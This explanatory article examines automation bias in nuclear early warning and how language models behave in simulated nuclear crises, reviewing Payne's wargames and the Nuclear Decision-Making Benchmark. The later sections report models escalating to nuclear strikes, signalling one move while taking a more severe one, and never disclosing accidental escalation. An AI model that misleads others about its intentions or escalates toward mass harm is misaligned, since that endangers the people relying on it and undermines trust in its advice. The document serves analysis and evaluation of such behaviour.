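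This is encouraging because it suggests that some military groups overtrust AI less than the public does, but it is much weaker evidence that military training is the reason. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, mostly before they could have used ChatGPT. The cadets were volunteers from one academy and had far better practice scores, 77 per cent against 52. Adjusting for those scores helps, but other differences between the groups remain. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what caused the difference in overtrust.

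They also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants couldn't change their answers in the rounds without advice. A cadet who resisted wrong advice might still have missed an aircraft that the software failed to report.

### Where people trust AI too little

Kahn and colleagues found more undertrust than overtrust. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds they analysed, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They followed wrong advice in only 3.9 and 9.0 per cent of the same rounds. (These figures are lower than the predicted chances above because they are shares of all the rounds, including those where the advice was right.)

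The undertrust figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, leaving 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. But each participant had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine possible conditions, so only about 524 easier rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians had any AI advice. Random advice should have contradicted the participant in only half of those.

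The totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many people counted as rejecting good advice were already right and had nothing to change. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable because it is based on answers that people changed.

Other evidence of undertrust comes mostly from what people say. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Two surveys of American military personnel found similarly mixed attitudes. One, by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, covered cadets. The other, by Lushenko alone, was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, some respondents in these surveys trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding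 of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

Such surveys help predict which systems officers will welcome, but are less useful for predicting how an officer will respond to an alarm. Skitka's students, for example, followed their aid's advice even though they doubted it. Kahn and colleagues call their experiment the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggest repeating it with sergeants and mid-career officers.

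In nuclear warning, undertrust could lead a crew to report a false alarm as well as dismiss a real one. If software correctly identified a bright spot as sunlight on a cloud, an officer who distrusted it might report a missile launch. None of these experiments tested that case, which should matter most to supporters of AI in early warning.

### An AI adviser in a nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis comes closer to nuclear decisions. Its 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises they learned what North Korea had done.

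One group had only the indicators. A second group also had a risk assessment from what they believed was an AI, which had been reliable in the first four crises. A third group had the same adviser, but for this group it gave an absurdly high estimate in one of those crises. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike.

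| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The adviser based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, so it had no extra information to justify the difference. Some participants apparently discounted those indicators because the adviser had a good record.

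These percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, and the three group sizes add up to the whole sample. The headline result is therefore the difference between 11 people in one group and 3 in another. With groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

The thesis has other limits, most of which its author acknowledges. About two-thirds of participants had no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested what happened when the adviser and the indicators disagreed. No group received the same advice from a person, so participants may have been deferring to expert-looking advice in general rather than to AI. They also had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, which is a president's choice, while Petrov had to decide what to report.

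The third group's result is the most useful for training. One visible failure was enough to bring launches back to about the level of the group without AI, and such failures would be easy to include in drills. But the final crisis tested only a doubtful warning, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing a failure would also make people ignore an AI that had correctly noticed something they had missed.

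### Belief in an opponent's automation

A government that doesn't much trust the software might still automate its nuclear forces if it thought this would frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation has that effect. They measured how people react to another country's automation, not how far people rely on their own.

Schwartz and Horowitz presented a scenario to 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide himself whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

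| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to defy it | "Strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

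The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not significantly less willing to defy it.

Members of parliament thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat (39.1 and 38.5 per cent on average), yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey results don't show which is right. The sample was small, and every member saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

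In the automated version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would seldom be so sure. Schwartz and Horowitz worry in a later article that a state might falsely claim to have such a system, according to a summary on the news site Fakti.bg. The experiment offers little evidence of how well that bluff would work.

Even a modest effect matters for the argument about trust. A government would ordinarily have a reason not to use launch software it knew was unreliable. In a contest of threats, however, the risk of an accident helps frighten the other side, so a government might adopt the software partly because it is unreliable, and better information about its reliability would do little to prevent that.

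The survey also found drawbacks for a country that makes such threats. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending, compared with a vague warning. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects.

### What carries over to crews and presidents

Warning crews might do better than the volunteers in these experiments. They know their equipment, practise together, and can telephone other command posts. They would also take a possible nuclear attack more seriously than a student takes a gauge on a screen. But expertise doesn't remove the problem, since radiologists at all levels of experience have read mammograms less accurately when software gave them wrong recommendations.

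There are also reasons to expect crews to do worse. The aid in Skitka's first experiment failed in 12 events out of 100, and the advice on aircraft was wrong half the time. Good warning software would fail far less often, so crews would have little practice at noticing when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The participants in the thesis started deferring to the AI after only four crises, and a crew might work with the same software for years.

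It is reasonable to expect some automation bias in a trained crew, since it has appeared among students, pilots and the general public, but these experiments don't show how much to expect. The share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from about 8 per cent of cadets to 65 per cent of Skitka's students. The studies used different tasks and ways of counting, and none of these figures would be a sensible input to an event tree.

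There is even less evidence about heads of state. A president would hear about the software's output from officers on a conference call and might not know that software was involved. None of these experiments tested how a mistake spreads from one person to the next, as the crew's misidentification of the airliner did on the Vincennes. The members of parliament are the participants most like national leaders, but they answered a policy question with no alarm or deadline.

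A military could measure the bias in its own crews by inserting rare errors into their drills without telling them. Some drills would need a false alarm that the raw data contradicted. Others would need a real attack that the software missed, or a false alarm that it correctly dismissed, so that the test also measured undertrust. Engineers would have to keep the simulated data off the live displays to avoid repeating the 1979 false alarm at NORAD.

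Each crew could be properly surprised only once. If 200 crews took part and 30 per cent of them accepted the false alarm, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, small enough to compare one display or training course with another. The method would not work for presidents, because there is only one at a time and they don't take part in the regular exercises.

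## Tests of language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the experiments on human reliance, researchers wrote the machine's advice themselves. Other researchers have tested what real LLMs recommend in a simulated nuclear crisis, or what the models do when they play a national leader.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame without nuclear options, about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model's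 decisions in a military crisis changed when they reworded the prompt or ran it again.

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests and what they counted. According to most press reports, models in one study used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. In the other, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

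### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when it attracted attention, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

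Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much bigger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then produced a signal and an action. In the signal, the model told its opponent what it would do, but its action could be different. Both sides moved at once, so neither could react to the other's choice until the next turn.

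The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side with the higher-scoring action, and a big enough lead won the game outright.

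None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves. Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring partly explains it, because a concession lost territory and the opponent could not offer anything in return.

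Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. They did so even less often after moves scoring 450 or more, for which Payne gives two figures, 14 and 18 per cent.

The models also misled each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions roughly matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but when it took actions scoring between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adjust.

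### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
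| Median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. Without one, it kept choosing restraint while it lost ground. On the last turn of a game about a race for mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it ordered a tactical nuclear strike.

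Against other models, GPT-5.2 reached a score of 450 in one of its four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which strongly encouraged the use of nuclear weapons. One brief included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the scenario quoted above in early rounds, when he did not enforce the deadline, so the deadline probably mattered.

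The deadline was a number of turns, so it did not limit the software's computing time. But it left a losing side with no later turn in which to recover. A president deciding whether to launch on warning has a similar problem.

The same scenario is the closest Payne came to testing a false alarm. Its brief said intelligence agencies had high confidence that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. Both players apparently received this warning, regardless of what the other was planning. In one game, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. In another, Gemini ordered an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4. One reason it gave, taken almost word for word from the brief, was that the window for pre-emptive action was closing.

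This was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 also reached that level twice by accident. In 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level moves, the simulation randomly replaced the chosen action with a more severe one, one to three steps higher, and told only the side that had made the move.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne's paper uses the figure for two measures. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The other is the share in which a side reached a score of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Both shares are 20 out of 21 games.

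Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses the 95 per cent figure in both senses. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* use it only for strikes. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says that about 75 per cent of games involved tactical strikes, which may be an average of the rates for Claude (86 per cent), Gemini (79 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (64 per cent).

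Some of the 20 games may not have included a nuclear strike. Two of the actions that score above 450 are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and no strike followed, only 17 of the 21 games (81 per cent) included a strike.

The count also seems to include accidents, since Payne includes both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars in that model's record. A tactical strike is one step above a threat against the enemy's forces, so a model could choose the threat and the simulation could carry out the strike instead. The 95 per cent is best described as the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike or higher, on purpose or by accident. That is still a very high rate, and it fits Payne's comment in Axios' *AI really likes using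 nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of having them play leaders. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

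In one escalation scenario, an adversary has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. In the team's published example, where China had attacked the United States, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat.

| Model | Chose a nuclear threat | Chose nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
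|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0 | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Across the eight models, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

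A model's record on escalation is a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements in 54 per cent of answers, more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

The results on stopping other countries' programmes call for some caution, because in the worked example for that subject, the option labelled "no intervention" is a military operation and the one labelled "high intervention" is to take no action. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but if it was also in the scoring, some of the reported results would be reversed.

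### Countries, wording and missing options

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose one in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, and under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate for North Korea was 55 per cent. Claude's highest rate was 16 per cent, for Pakistan.

Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different forces and doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A model's answers might also mix what a country should do with what people expect it to do. The benchmark did not test forecasting, but if an analyst used such a model to forecast North Korean behaviour, the same tendency could make an attack seem more likely before there was any alarm.

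Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects. One version of each escalation prompt added that the threat was existential and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, often one that some officials favoured. This raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three models: DeepSeek by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. The two sentences always appeared together, so it is unclear which one mattered. Even so, if an official includes his own opinion in a question, the model's answer may partly repeat that opinion, and he may mistake it for independent advice.

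Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent (2026), who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Fixed options may push models towards answers they wouldn't otherwise give. To check this, the team added "None of the above" to a tenth of the scenarios and asked models that chose it to describe what they would recommend instead. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. Most of the 40 alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included anything nuclear.

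The two specialists then compared each alternative with the answer the same model had usually given before. At least one saw a match in 28 cases, but both did in only 20. Of the 12 cases with no match, the alternative moved towards restraint or cooperation in eight and towards more force in four. The fixed options therefore probably distorted the escalation results only a little, although the check covered just eight escalation scenarios.

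### Why the two studies look so different

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of model can't explain why its results differed. It reached the level of a tactical strike in all of Payne's games with a deadline, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne's headline figure is a share of games, and an average game had about 16 turns, or 31 moves by both sides. If each move had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the level of a tactical strike, 96 per cent of games would get there at least once. Payne's tables imply that the models chose an action at that level or above in between 4 and 11 per cent of all moves. The comparable figure for nuclear use in the benchmark is about 0.7 per cent, averaged over the eight models. The gap between these figures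 is still wide, but much narrower.

Payne's rules explain some of the remaining difference. In his simulation, a model had to beat an opponent, and the side that took the more severe action gained ground. A model could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack if the other side didn't do the same on that turn. The benchmark had no score, so models weren't penalized for restraint.

The two studies also gave the models different roles. Payne told each model that it was a leader with a reputation to protect, and gave one of the two leaders a taste for dramatic gestures. Models often cited these traits as reasons to escalate. Jensen and colleagues told the model only that it was an adviser. Payne's games also ran for many turns, each building on the last, so a nuclear strike could be a small step from the previous move, while each benchmark question was separate from the others.

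The options offered probably explain less of the difference. Two of the benchmark's five options were nuclear (40%), compared with ten of Payne's 30 (33%), so choosing at random would have produced a higher share of nuclear answers in the benchmark.

Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use hardly restrains models, while Jensen and colleagues find their results consistent with such a taboo. Both conclusions may be too general, given how differently GPT-5.2 behaved in the two settings. Payne also suggests that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, since we can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. Neither study tested people on the same scenarios, so we don't know whether human players would have been more restrained under Payne's scoring.

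### Whether the tests say anything about real use

Payne's models may have treated the crisis as a game. A related criticism is that the Cold War setting steered them. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it played, and that the three behaved very differently with identical briefs. This shows that the setting didn't dictate their play, but each could still have been trying to win a game in its own way.

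A model may be unable to tell a real crisis from a wargame, because it receives only text, and an officer's question about a real crisis could look much like a wargame scenario. Jensen and colleagues also used real countries, and the models often reasoned from real policies. In the "None of the above" check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

No government is known to use LLMs in the way Payne did, and he agrees that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. But he argues that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and that understanding how models reason about escalation is useful preparation. The benchmark is closer to a plausible use, because military planners prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare. The Pentagon's use of Claude to rank targets in Iran shows that a military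 can quickly adopt a general-purpose model for such work. But a model inside a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system as it is actually set up.

Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and Jensen and colleagues say their findings hold only for the versions they tested. There is some evidence that a developer's models behave similarly from one generation to the next. In an earlier study of simple games in which two players could cooperate or cheat, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that an older generation of Google's models was ruthless and that OpenAI's cooperated even when opponents exploited them. Payne sees similar styles in the nuclear games, but this evidence is weak because a deadline reversed GPT-5.2's style. Both teams have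 published their materials, so others can repeat the tests on newer models, which is safer than assuming that a more capable model will be calmer or more dangerous.

### Aggression and reliability

An aggressive adviser can still be reliable. If a colonel always recommends slightly more force than the situation calls for, his commander can learn to allow for it. It is much harder to allow for an adviser who, given the same facts, recommends a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next.

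If a model recommends a nuclear option in 30 per cent of runs of a particular prompt, two officers who each run that prompt once will get conflicting advice about that option 42 per cent of the time. Unless they compare answers, each sees only a fluent argument for one option, with no sign that another run could have produced a different recommendation.

Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Jensen and colleagues set it at 1, which allows a fair amount, and shuffled the order of the options each time. A lower temperature and a fixed order would make the answers more consistent, but mostly by hiding how close the decision was. In the example, taking the majority of five runs would cut the chance of nuclear advice from 30 to 16 per cent, but the officer would no longer see that the model's answers were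 split.

Showing the officer all five answers would be more useful. In June 1980, crews distrusted the warning partly because different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. An officer could likewise see from a three-to-two split that the advice deserves little weight.

Consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. The benchmark has no correct answers, because experts disagree, so it can't show which model gives the best advice.

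The models' forecasts in Payne's study are a partial exception, because each can be checked against the opponent's actual move. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of that move 66 per cent of the time, but 6 per cent of them, and 11 per cent of GPT-5.2's, were at least 200 points too low. An error that large is equivalent to predicting a threat and getting a nuclear attack on a base at home. Some of the worst errors came near a deadline, when Claude and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay restrained because it always had been. An officer who had seen them forecast accurately in earlier turns would have had good reason to trust these forecasts.

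The 46 simulated accidents, spread over 18 games, exposed another weakness. In the cases Payne describes, the opponent attributed the sudden escalation to the other leader's character and did not consider a malfunction. Deliberate deception was common in these games, so that was often a sensible guess, but it is a dangerous habit in an adviser that may have to interpret a real accident. Payne had also prompted the models to consider telling the other side when a move was unintended, and none ever did. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow relies on governments telling each other about accidents, so an official who let such a model draft messages in a crisis would have to add the explanation himself.
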